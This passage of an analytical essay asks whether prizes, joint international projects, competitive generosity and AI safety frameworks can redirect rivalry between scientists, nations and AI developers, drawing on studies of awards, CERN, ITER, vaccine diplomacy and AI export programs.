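Jin and colleagues describe the link between prizes and a topic's growth as a correlation. A prize committee may recognize that a topic is about to grow before the number of papers rises, in which case the topic would have grown anyway. Even if the prizes did cause the growth, much of it must have come from other topics. Star scientists who enter a topic were already working on something else. About half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, but most of these would probably have become scientists without the prize and written about another subject.

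### What the neighbors lose

A prize can also drive people away from a subject. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018) examined what happened to researchers working close to a winner. The winners were 393 American biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a high honor in mid-career. The appointment also brings research money, so the study does not isolate the effect of prestige. Gallus et al. (2025) note that fellowships and grants blur the line between an award and a payment.

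Reschke and colleagues used the US National Library of Medicine's software for suggesting similar articles to find papers close to the winners' recent work. They paired each of these neighboring papers with one on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue. All the papers had appeared before the appointment, so the award could not have changed their content. Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend until the announcement. Afterward, the neighbors received about 7 percent fewer citations a year than the comparison papers, and they had not recovered by the end of the study.

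*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014), an earlier paper on the same award, found that winners' existing articles gained only a small, brief boost in citations, so the winner did not simply collect the citations that the neighbors lost. Reschke and colleagues think other researchers treated the area as the winner's territory and moved away from it. The losses were mainly among papers on closely related subjects. Papers by the winner's past collaborators lost nothing, however, and in the least cited fields, which had the most to gain from endorsement, neighboring papers received more citations than before.

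These losses don't necessarily contradict the growth that Jin and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A broad topic can attract newcomers while older papers closely related to the winner's lose readers. The Hughes award may also affect a field differently from the 405 prizes in the larger study. The Hughes data give stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the change came right at the announcement and was smaller for less closely related papers.

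Winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published less afterward than similar mathematicians who had not won, according to research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran described in NBER's *Prizes and Productivity*. About half of the drop came from winners trying unfamiliar subjects, which takes time. The rest may have occurred because some winners no longer felt they had to compete as hard, as one would expect if gaining standing satisfies the wish for it. But the medal goes to only a few people, who must be under 40, and their rivalry in mathematics was not dangerous to begin with.

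### What makes a goal suitable?

The sponsor must be able to tell whether someone has met the goal. Anyone could see that Lindbergh had landed in Paris. The longitude officials had a precise figure for accuracy but also wanted a practical method, and most of their quarrel with Harrison was about that vaguer requirement.

Entrants also shouldn't be able to pass the test without solving the underlying problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted vehicles that could find their own way across a desert. A team that knew the course could have mapped the obstacles beforehand, so DARPA released the route only two hours before the start.

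A goal can be easy to check and hard to cheat on but still not be worth the effort. The Ansari prize led to a working spacecraft, but Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, began commercial flights only in 2023, and few people can afford a ticket.

ARC Prize, a series of competitions in artificial intelligence, illustrates all three difficulties. The computer scientist François Chollet devised its puzzles to test whether AI can handle problems unlike any it has seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI." The latest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system into small game-like worlds without giving it the rules or the goal. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of these worlds, while frontier models scored below 1 percent.

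In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the company's new model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9 percent with different software around it, supplied by OpenAI. Such software controls, among other things, what a model can remember between steps. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It also used an adapted setup, and scored 70.3 percent on the standard one.

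Both figures are fair, since a customer would also use the model with supporting software. But a developer competing for prestige can advertise whichever is higher, much as both sides claimed victory at the 1958 track meet. A sponsor that pays prize money has to choose one set of conditions beforehand. ARC Prize does this in its cash competitions, where entrants' programs must run offline on puzzles the organizers keep secret, and winners publish their methods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the 2025 winner's score on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, as 24.03 percent. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the best entry a year later scored 91.25 percent, and four teams passed 85 percent, which entitled them to share a $150,000 bonus pool.

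People disagree more about whether the goal is worth reaching. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive but not proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expected the model to do best where its answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Prizes in general also favor checkable problems, because a sponsor can reward only what it can check. ARC Prize chooses its puzzles to show what AI still lacks for general intelligence, so the prize's value depends partly on whether achieving general intelligence sooner would be good.

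### More talent, same rivalry

The DARPA Grand Challenge attracted the kind of people a sponsor hopes for. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team in 2005, later started Google's self-driving car project and recruited engineers from rival teams. But DARPA held the race to help meet Congress's goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The contest brought university engineers and volunteers to a military problem without taking anyone away from building weapons. DARPA has since used the same format for other security problems, including an AI Cyber Challenge.

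None of the researchers who studied these prizes measured whether a harmful activity shrank. If an inventor moved from threshing machines to reapers, or a biologist moved away from a prizewinner's subject, the prize shifted effort from one harmless pursuit to another. A prize could reduce a dangerous rivalry only if it drew away people or money sustaining that rivalry and the rivals didn't replace what they lost, though a large company can usually hire someone else.

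ARC Prize shows that a frontier developer may have to give up little to compete for an honor. OpenAI earned its 100 percent with the flagship model it was already selling, so the score gave it another success to advertise in the main race. The cash competition is more likely to attract independent researchers and small laboratories. It may even add to the talent available for the race, because the skills that win it are useful to the big developers. A prize for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, would be stronger evidence that prizes can redirect ambition if its entrants left work on more powerful models and their employers did not replace them.

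## Can rival countries share the prestige of one large project?

Unlike prize contests and matches, a joint project puts rival countries on the same side. Bertoli hoped to do this by having neighboring countries enter one football team. Tajfel and Turner's theory of group pride would suggest that when France and Germany build a particle accelerator together, people in both countries can be proud of the discoveries made with it.

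Countries that share a project still have to settle who hosts it, who runs it, whose companies get the contracts and whose name goes on the results. The European Space Agency awards contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what their government pays. This sometimes means that work goes to a firm that is not the best or cheapest, but it gives every government something to show its voters.

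| Project | Who took part | Who paid | Who got the credit | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | 12 European states in 1954, 25 by 2025 | Members, according to national income | All members, through very large research teams | Ended cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024 |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | United States, Soviet Union | Each paid for its own ship | Both equally | No joint mission for 20 years |
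| International Space Station | United States, Russia, Canada, Japan, 11 European states | Mostly each for its own parts, the United States by far the most | Each partner for its own modules and crew | Continued after Russia's invasions of Ukraine |
| ITER, a fusion reactor | China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, United States | EU about 45 percent, the others about 9 percent each | All members, who share the inventions | Russia kept supplying parts |
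| SESAME, an X-ray source in Jordan | Members have included Israel, Iran, Egypt, Turkey and the Palestinian Authority | Members, with much equipment donated from outside | The teams that use it | Israel and Iran both stayed for years |

### Dividing the honors

Nine years after the Second World War, France and West Germany were among the founders of CERN. The founders chose a site in neutral Switzerland over several others, including one near Paris. Each member has one vote on the council, as Chatham House explains, so a large contributor can't outvote the rest. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

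CERN also keeps some rivalry inside the laboratory. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors and raced to find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964. They announced the discovery together in 2012, and a joint paper three years later listed more than 5,000 authors. Every member state could have claimed a share of the success, whichever team had been ahead.

But pride in membership can create a rivalry with outsiders. CERN has warned that Europe and the United States could lose their lead in particle physics if China builds a larger collider, according to Swissinfo's *Tech Billionaires Back $1 Billion for CERN’s Next Physics Breakthrough*. China left that collider out of its latest five-year plan.

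Sharing prestige equally can also affect a project's engineering. Earlier docking systems had an active half and a passive half. For Apollo-Soyuz, American and Soviet engineers designed a system with matching halves, so that either ship could rescue the other and neither country had to take the passive role.

ITER, a joint fusion project, shows how expensive such bargains can become. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the project to President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in 1985. The partners later argued over whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for the right to nominate the first director and a share of the contracts and research posts about twice its share of the cost.

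ITER's members contribute mostly by making parts, which gives each member's industry work and experience. South Korea and Europe made different sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and engineers later had to repair sections that did not fit together precisely enough to weld. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start the machine in 2016. By 2024 the estimated cost had passed €20 billion, and ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The pandemic and the difficulty of the technology caused some of the delay, and dividing the work among seven members added to it.

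### When one side tries to win alone

The United States planned its Superconducting Super Collider in the 1980s to retake the lead in particle physics. Reagan approved the machine in 1987, and the government chose a site in Texas the following year. Washington then asked other countries to help pay, but they had little reason to finance a project whose design, location and national purpose the Americans had already settled, and Japan never committed. Support in Congress also weakened once the other states competing for the site had lost.

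By 1993 the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and Congress canceled the collider after workers had dug about 14 miles of a 54-mile tunnel. The United States agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's new collider only in 1997, four years after canceling its own.

The race to read the human genome set a public project against a private company. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990, released its data daily. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, and promised to finish first. The public project set earlier deadlines. An American official then brought Venter and Francis Collins, the public project's leader, together at his own home. In June 2000 the two men announced a tie at the White House, although neither side had a complete genome.

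President Bill Clinton declared a tie between Celera and the public project, much as elders did for football matches in the Eastern Highlands. Both sides shared the honor, but they kept quarreling. They couldn't agree to publish jointly, so they published in rival journals in February 2001, then argued over how much Celera had relied on the public data. Celera also charged some users for its own data until the public project had covered the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that this had reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent.

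### What survived the war in Ukraine

CERN began working with Soviet physicists under formal agreements in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). The cooperation continued after the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Physics Today reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that CERN's researchers disagreed about whether to cut them off.

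Russia was an observer, not a member, and its agreement with CERN renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. CERN (2023) announced that the agreement would end on November 30, 2024, but that Russians working for institutes outside Russia could stay. About 90 had moved to such institutes by autumn 2024, according to a CERN spokesman quoted by The Moscow Times (2024). CERN also kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, which has member countries besides Russia, although the two organizations withdrew each other's observer status (Meduza, 2024).

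The European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover, but Russia was much harder to remove from the space station. The American side supplies much of the station's power, and the Russian side has provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. The head of Russia's space agency made threats in 2022, but that July his agency and NASA agreed to carry each other's astronauts, and Russia later said it would stay until at least 2028.

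ITER's treaty has no simple way to expel a member, and Russia was making parts that the others needed, including a large magnet delivered in 2023. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes Russia's continuing role in ITER as an exception to the EU's break with Moscow. By contrast, CERN could manage without Russian institutes, and the Mars rover could wait for replacement parts. These cases suggest that a shared project survives a crisis when its members can't easily finish it without each other.

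A shared project can survive without making its members friendlier. Americans and Russians were living together on the International Space Station when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SESAME brought Israelis and Iranians into one organization, but in 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists connected with it, and in 2025 Israel and Iran went to war.

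### Do projects cause good relations?

All five projects began when relations were improving or had recently improved. France and West Germany had agreed to pool their coal and steel before they founded CERN. Nixon approved Apollo-Soyuz at the 1972 summit where he signed the missile limits, Gorbachev proposed ITER during a thaw, and Russia joined the space station after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The plans for SESAME grew out of the Middle East peace talks of the 1990s.

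The space station provides a better test of channeling, because American officials hoped it would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. It did give Russian companies work when their government could hardly pay them, and some engineers may have stayed for that reason. But in 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the station because it was worried about Russian help with Iran's missiles. Nobody knows how much more help Iran would have received without the station project.

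Political conflict clearly damages science. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger showed in 2018 that the First World War and then the boycott of German scientists cut the flow of knowledge between the two camps and lowered scientists' output. Evidence that scientific projects reduce conflict is much weaker, and most of it concerns international organizations in general. In 2004, the political scientists Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found that an organization's effect on peace depended on its powers and purpose. Organizations with strong institutions and a role in security did the most for peace, which gives little support to the idea that a laboratory would have the same effect.

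Shared membership can also divide the world into camps. PsyPost describes a 2015 study by Skyler Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha, who combined ties based on democracy, trade and membership in international organizations. They found more conflict when these ties grouped countries into separate clusters.

In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, and China built its own space station. The United States now leads the Artemis lunar program, and about 60 countries have signed its principles. China and Russia lead about a dozen partners in planning a separate lunar base. Thailand and Senegal have joined both programs, but most countries have joined one or neither. Members of each program share its prestige, but the two groups remain rivals.

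### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the GCSP, a security policy center there. Since then, people have used the phrase for projects with quite different aims.

Europe's version, which has the most political support, is mainly a way to catch up. In *CERN for AI*, the think tank CFG argued that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any one European government or company, and put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. On December 2, 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, nonprofit laboratory with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and governments plan to provide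 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, whereas the largest AI companies use hundreds of thousands.

The laboratory is supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) used the words "win the AI race" in its headline about the launch summit. The countries involved were not dangerous rivals to begin with, and their joint project may add another competitor. Unlike CERN, it relies heavily on private money. An association of European AI laboratories listed purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's success, according to *The European Commission is playing with words*.

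In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) suggests that the EU and Canada together build a public alternative to the AI companies' models for scientists. He worries that researchers can't trust a company with their unpublished ideas when it may be competing with them for the same discovery. A public system could protect those ideas and give researchers fairer access to the tools, but he accepts that it would not stop companies from pursuing scientific results.

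The most ambitious version would combine the leading projects. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan to put the training of all frontier models in one international facility, with inspectors and controls on chips to keep anyone from building a rival. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors a coalition of democracies with at least a temporary monopoly, so that the coalition could slow down at dangerous moments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also supports pooling the work, but he has no detailed plan that would fit the interests of the companies and governments involved.

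A merger would reduce the number of racers, but a coalition without China might make the remaining race more hostile. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 72 percent with five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability. Merging them into two teams lowers it to 56 percent if enmity stays the same, but only to 67 percent if enmity rises to 1. To limit such hostility, Forethought proposes giving outsiders major benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

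### Why AI is harder to share than physics

The Higgs boson has no commercial or military use. ITER's partners could agree to share inventions partly because commercial fusion was decades away. A member that shares a leading AI model gives up more than first place, because the model brings in customers immediately and may help an army or an intelligence agency.

Most of the leading AI developers are also private companies. CERN's governments could commit their physicists by treaty, but a government that wanted to merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work would have to buy them out, compel them or persuade their shareholders. Countries and teams have usually shared a project when they doubted they could succeed alone. European states after 1945 could not match American accelerators, and the US House of Representatives voted to keep the American space station by a single vote in June 1993,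 shortly before Russia joined. The leading AI companies still think they can win, so they have less reason to share a project.

The other difficulty is that an AI model can be copied. A country that leaves CERN can't take the collider with it, but a member of an AI project could leave with a copy of the model or the method for training it. The mutual dependence that kept Russia in the space station would disappear as soon as the work succeeded. The partners could keep the model in one guarded facility, but each would have to trust whoever controlled it.

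### A project limited to safety

These problems are smaller if the project studies only how to make AI safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Members would lose little by sharing a precaution, such as a better test for dangerous behavior, and might gain if a rival copied it, since an accident in one country could hurt the others. This is the strongest version of the proposal and the closest to CERN's rule that members publish what they find.

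Rival companies already cooperate a little through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that pays for outside safety research and arranges for members to exchange information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for going further through direct agreements, including agreements to test each other's models.

An international laboratory would still depend on companies for the models it studied. Chatham House warns that the laboratory might learn of problems late, and that giving it copies of the models could help thieves or competitors. It also worries that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see new systems being built. Some methods, such as tests for a particular danger, might need only supervised access to a model, but others might need a complete copy of the newest one. Neither Washington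 nor Beijing is likely to give such a copy to a laboratory the other helps run.

Government support is also limited. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and China has proposed its own cooperation body. Neither the United States nor China has committed to a joint safety laboratory. Such a laboratory could make each new model less dangerous, but both countries could keep racing to build the next one. It also might not draw many researchers away from that race because, as Chatham House warns, some would find it less attractive to work without the most capable models.

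## Does competing to be generous help recipients and calm rivals?

Rivals who won't share a project can still compete to do more for other people. Psychologists call it competitive altruism when people try to outdo one another in generosity because it raises their status, as hosts did at potlatches. It looks like an ideal way to redirect status competition, since even the loser's gifts are useful to somebody.

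### Giving in front of an audience

Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Nice guys finish first*, tested the idea in three experiments. In one, described in their draft of the paper, *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006), 66 students in groups of three each received 100 pence and chose how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally. A student who put in all 100 pence got back only 67 pence from their own contribution, but if all three put in everything, each would end up with 200 pence.

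Half the groups then saw what each member had given. Those groups saw the students who gave more as higher in status (correlation 0.60), and 82 percent of their members chose the largest giver as leader. In the groups that did not see the gifts, 36 percent did, about what chance would produce. Gifts rose in the next round only where they were public, to an average of 68 pence, compared with 57 in the private groups. Concern for reputation may explain this, but students who saw the gifts may also have been matching what others gave.

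Restraint also brought status. In another experiment, three students drew money from a shared pot of 500 pence and got nothing if together they took more than it held. The student who took the least earned less than the others but received the highest status ratings and was the others' favorite partner for a later task. In the remaining experiment, givers gained more status when giving cost them more.

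For a gift to raise someone's status, other people have to see it, be able to compare it with rivals' gifts, and believe it was costly. Someone with £100 can give away £50, but someone with £40 can't, so a large gift is evidence of wealth as well as kindness. These conditions can favor impressive gifts over useful ones. Hardy and Van Vugt mention men in Micronesia who sometimes fish by torchlight, a skilled and very visible method, when other methods would be more efficient.

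In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the psychologist Robert Livingston explains that generosity makes people more admired but also makes them look less tough. Building clinics therefore won't help a government that wants its rivals to fear it.

Rival governments also differ from the students because each student's gift made the other two richer. If the United States pays for a clinic in Kenya, China gains nothing and may lose influence there. A contest in generosity could therefore help the recipients and raise the donors' standing while making the donors more hostile to each other.

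### Aid during and after the Cold War

During the Cold War, a Western donor that threatened to cut off aid unless a government held free elections risked driving that government to the Soviet side, and the government knew this. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) argues that such threats were therefore not credible. Its reanalysis of an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War.

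Bermeo (2015), in *Aid Is Not Oil*, found a similar result for 1973 to 2010. On average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, though strategically important autocracies could still use it to resist change afterward. The Soviet collapse changed much else in these countries, including the example their democrats could point to, so aid conditions may explain only part of the difference.

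Many African governments were worse off without the rivalry. Mkandawire (2010) describes how they could no longer play one donor off against another. This, along with debt and falling export prices, forced them to accept economic policies that their creditors favored. Western aid to the region also fell in the early 1990s, partly because donors had less use for client states. Competition had probably brought governments more money with fewer conditions, but a government that receives aid without conditions may still neglect its citizens.

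China's growth as a lender and donor gave those governments a choice again, and some welcomed it. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, wrote in 2008 that China's approach suited Africa's needs better than Europe's slow and patronizing one. Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, praised Chinese aid in 2018 for coming without conditions, the same month Denmark withheld aid over a Tanzanian politician's threats against gay people.

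Aid was less effective at winning over ordinary people. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021) combined surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of aid projects. They found that Chinese aid did not increase support for China among the people it was meant to help, and may have reduced it. Chinese aid also increased support for Britain and France. American aid appeared to increase support for the United States and for democratic values such as belief in elections.

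Rothel (2025), in *Geopolitics and Subnational Aid Allocation*, found that Western donors respond strategically to Chinese projects when deciding where to place their own. The United States and Germany did so most consistently in sub-Saharan Africa. This is evidence that aid has become part of the rivalry rather than a substitute for it.

### Vaccines promised and delivered

COVID-19 vaccines met the conditions for competitive altruism unusually well because people badly wanted them and often knew which country theirs came from. *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023) followed people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru from January 2021, around the start of mass vaccination, until May and June. It compared people who became eligible at about the same time in the same country, because the vaccine they got depended largely on what the local site had in stock.

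On average, people were 7 percentage points more likely to trust the government of the country they believed had developed their vaccine. The increase was 11 points for Britain and 10 for China, which was by far the least trusted at the start. The estimates for the United States (up 7) and Russia (down 5) were so imprecise that there may have been no effect.

In an experiment at the end of the survey, some people learned how many doses each country had supplied. They were 12 points more likely to trust a government that had supplied the most doses than one that had supplied the fewest. People also became more cynical about the senders' motives, but the belief that a government wanted to stop the virus outweighed this. The survey ran online, left out people who had been eager for a vaccine from the start, and covered only a few months, so the effect may differ in the wider population and may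 not have lasted.

China gained more trust from vaccines in Latin America than from aid projects in Africa. Most people had a clearer personal reason to be grateful for a vaccine than for a road or public building, though the two regions may also see China differently.

Donors promised doses much faster than they delivered them. The table combines figures from Think Global Health's *Billions Committed, Millions Delivered* with later figures from Oxfam's *Latest data suggests rich countries are likely to have already secured majority*, which did not cover China.

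| Donor | Promised by November 2021 | Delivered by November 2021 | Delivered by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1 billion | 272 million | 551 million of 1.2 billion |
| China | 850 million | 89 million | No comparable figure |
| EU, Norway and Iceland | 500 million | 112 million | 395 million of 700 million |
| Japan | 60 million | 32 million | 38 million of 60 million |

China's share is low partly because it had just raised its pledge from 100 million doses to 850 million. It had already delivered most of the original pledge. According to *China's Vaccine Diplomacy and Its Implications for Global Health Governance*, it pledged to donate 600 million doses to Africa alone. Its pledges now made it look like one of the two most generous donors, even though it had delivered fewer donated doses than the Europeans. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine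 inequity* notes that people used the word "donation" for both pledged doses and doses that had arrived.

The gifts mattered to recipients, making up 543 million of the 910 million doses that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, delivered in 2021. But many did not go where people needed them most. Think Global Health found that the United States had sent half its donated doses to 22 Asian countries, with the largest amounts going to places where it was competing with China for influence, such as Indonesia and Vietnam. Cambodia received so many doses from various donors that it gave some away, while 42 countries with 1.1 billion people and very low vaccination rates had received enough to fully vaccinate only a tenth of their people.

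Nobody knows how many doses the donors would have given without the rivalry. The US government said it wanted to counter Russian and Chinese influence, so competition may have increased the number of doses given while distorting who received them.

There is no sign that competing to donate vaccines improved relations between the donors. China tried to use vaccines to make Guyana and Paraguay comply with its position on Taiwan, according to Think Global Health. Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte said American doses had persuaded him to keep a military agreement with the United States. In both cases, the gift became part of the dispute that a harmless contest is supposed to replace.

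### AI offers from governments and companies

China and the United States now both present themselves as the country that will bring AI to the rest of the world. China has run AI workshops for developing countries since 2024. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

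China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the next day President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if 100 countries share them equally. The new organization exists, but most of the training has yet to take place. The training will probably tie recipients to China less tightly than a loan would, but officials who train there will know Chinese systems best, and China will host the body in which members discuss common rules.

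The American program sells AI instead of giving it away. President Trump created it in July 2025 to help companies export complete packages of computing equipment, models and software. The companies it selects get faster export licensing and priority for federal credit. The Commerce Department is also setting up a gateway for these exports, the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI.

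By November 2026 the department had chosen 33 groups of companies, including one with the software company Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). But companies could apply for help with particular foreign deals only from November 30 (新浪网, 2026, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*), so by early December the program had hardly had time to deliver anything to buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A sale at the market price is also weak evidence of generosity, because the seller gives up nothing.

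In February 2026, the White House announced a scheme closer to a gift, a Tech Corps to help partner countries use American AI. It is part of the Peace Corps, the agency that sends American volunteers abroad. Unlike the conscripts in James's labor army, the volunteers would also be promoting their country's products. The scheme is less than a year old, so they have had little time to produce results.

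Some companies have delivered more quickly. In late 2025 OpenAI gave people in India a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and Google offered customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of a more expensive Google plan. These offers were valuable to users, but they were also free trials in a huge market, and people who build their work around one company's product may find it hard to leave when the trial ends. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. This is closer to aid, but patients will benefit only if the tools work and the clinics can afford to keep them.

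None of this has made Washington and Beijing less competitive over AI. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, as saying of the export program, "This is a race America has to win." The program may even intensify the main contest, since foreign sales help pay for the next generation of models.

### Bargaining power and dependence

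Governments that both rival powers want as partners can benefit from the competition. *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026) argues that the United States will need strategic relationships with African markets, starting with Kenya, to carry out its global AI agenda. If so, Kenya can ask for benefits such as local training or computing capacity in return. A country that neither rival much wants as a partner has less to bargain with.

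Public reactions from recipients have mostly been diplomatic. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praising China's leadership. In the same article, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gives a reason smaller countries might join: "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

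The experience with vaccines suggests that recipients may worry about relying on others. Julia Kosgei of the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group that worked with Oxfam, complained that many countries waited a year for doses that then arrived all at once, often close to their expiry date. She said developing countries wanted the reliability and dignity of making their own vaccines.

AI can create a deeper dependence than vaccines, because a supplier can't take back a vaccine but can shut off a model that runs on the supplier's computers. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after a disagreement about safety, and Anthropic withdrew access to the model. 凤凰网's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), which retells an Axios report, cites an industry source who expected foreign customers to hesitate before buying American AI that Washington could turn off at any time.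 Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but a hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have had to find a replacement immediately. A government can reduce this risk by using several suppliers or, if it can afford the chips and staff, by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

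## Can AI developers be made to compete on safety?

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, builds frontier models while warning about their dangers. It has long argued that a careful company near the front of the industry can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped this would start a "race to the top," in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards."

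Safety gives an AI developer no competitive advantage unless somebody rewards it. Anthropic's argument that developers can compete on safety relies on researchers who prefer a careful employer, customers who don't want a model that misbehaves, and regulators who may turn the best existing practice into a rule for everyone. Most of these people can't inspect a company's precautions, so they have to go by its reputation.

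Developers are most likely to compete on safety when precautions are cheap. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 2 units of profit, and a developer that has it takes customers and recruits worth 5 from one that doesn't. The first to adopt it gains 3. Its rival loses 5, and can win that back by spending 2. Once both have it, neither has an advantage, so each is 2 worse off than at the start, but the public is safer. If the safeguard cost 20, no developer would adopt it, however much danger it would prevent. Developers may also skip a cheap safeguard if outsiders can't tell whether it is there.

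### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic considers its policy successful partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But governments were asking for much the same thing at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| November 2023 | Britain holds an AI safety summit, after asking leading developers to publish their safety policies |
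| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish theirs by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft, as a summit opens in Paris |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks |

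The best evidence of imitation is that OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic. Meta took 17 months. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed Meta within about a week, just as the commitment made in Seoul fell due. A deadline explains that timing much better than gradual imitation does.

Governments seem to have had less influence on what the frameworks contained. In Seoul, companies agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anthropic's policy already had this structure. METR, the evaluation group, had helped Anthropic with the policy and was urging other developers to write one, so some of the similarity may come from METR's advice. Most likely, companies used Anthropic and METR's work as a template, and wrote their frameworks when they did because governments had set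 a deadline.

Some developers didn't follow through even with both an example and a deadline. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese one then called Zhipu, both signed in Seoul. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging them to publish a full framework.

The frameworks may have had their most lasting effect through the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that stops caring about its reputation still has to obey these laws. But the laws mostly concern publishing and following a framework, and leave developers much freedom over how strict to make it.

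### What Anthropic changed about pausing

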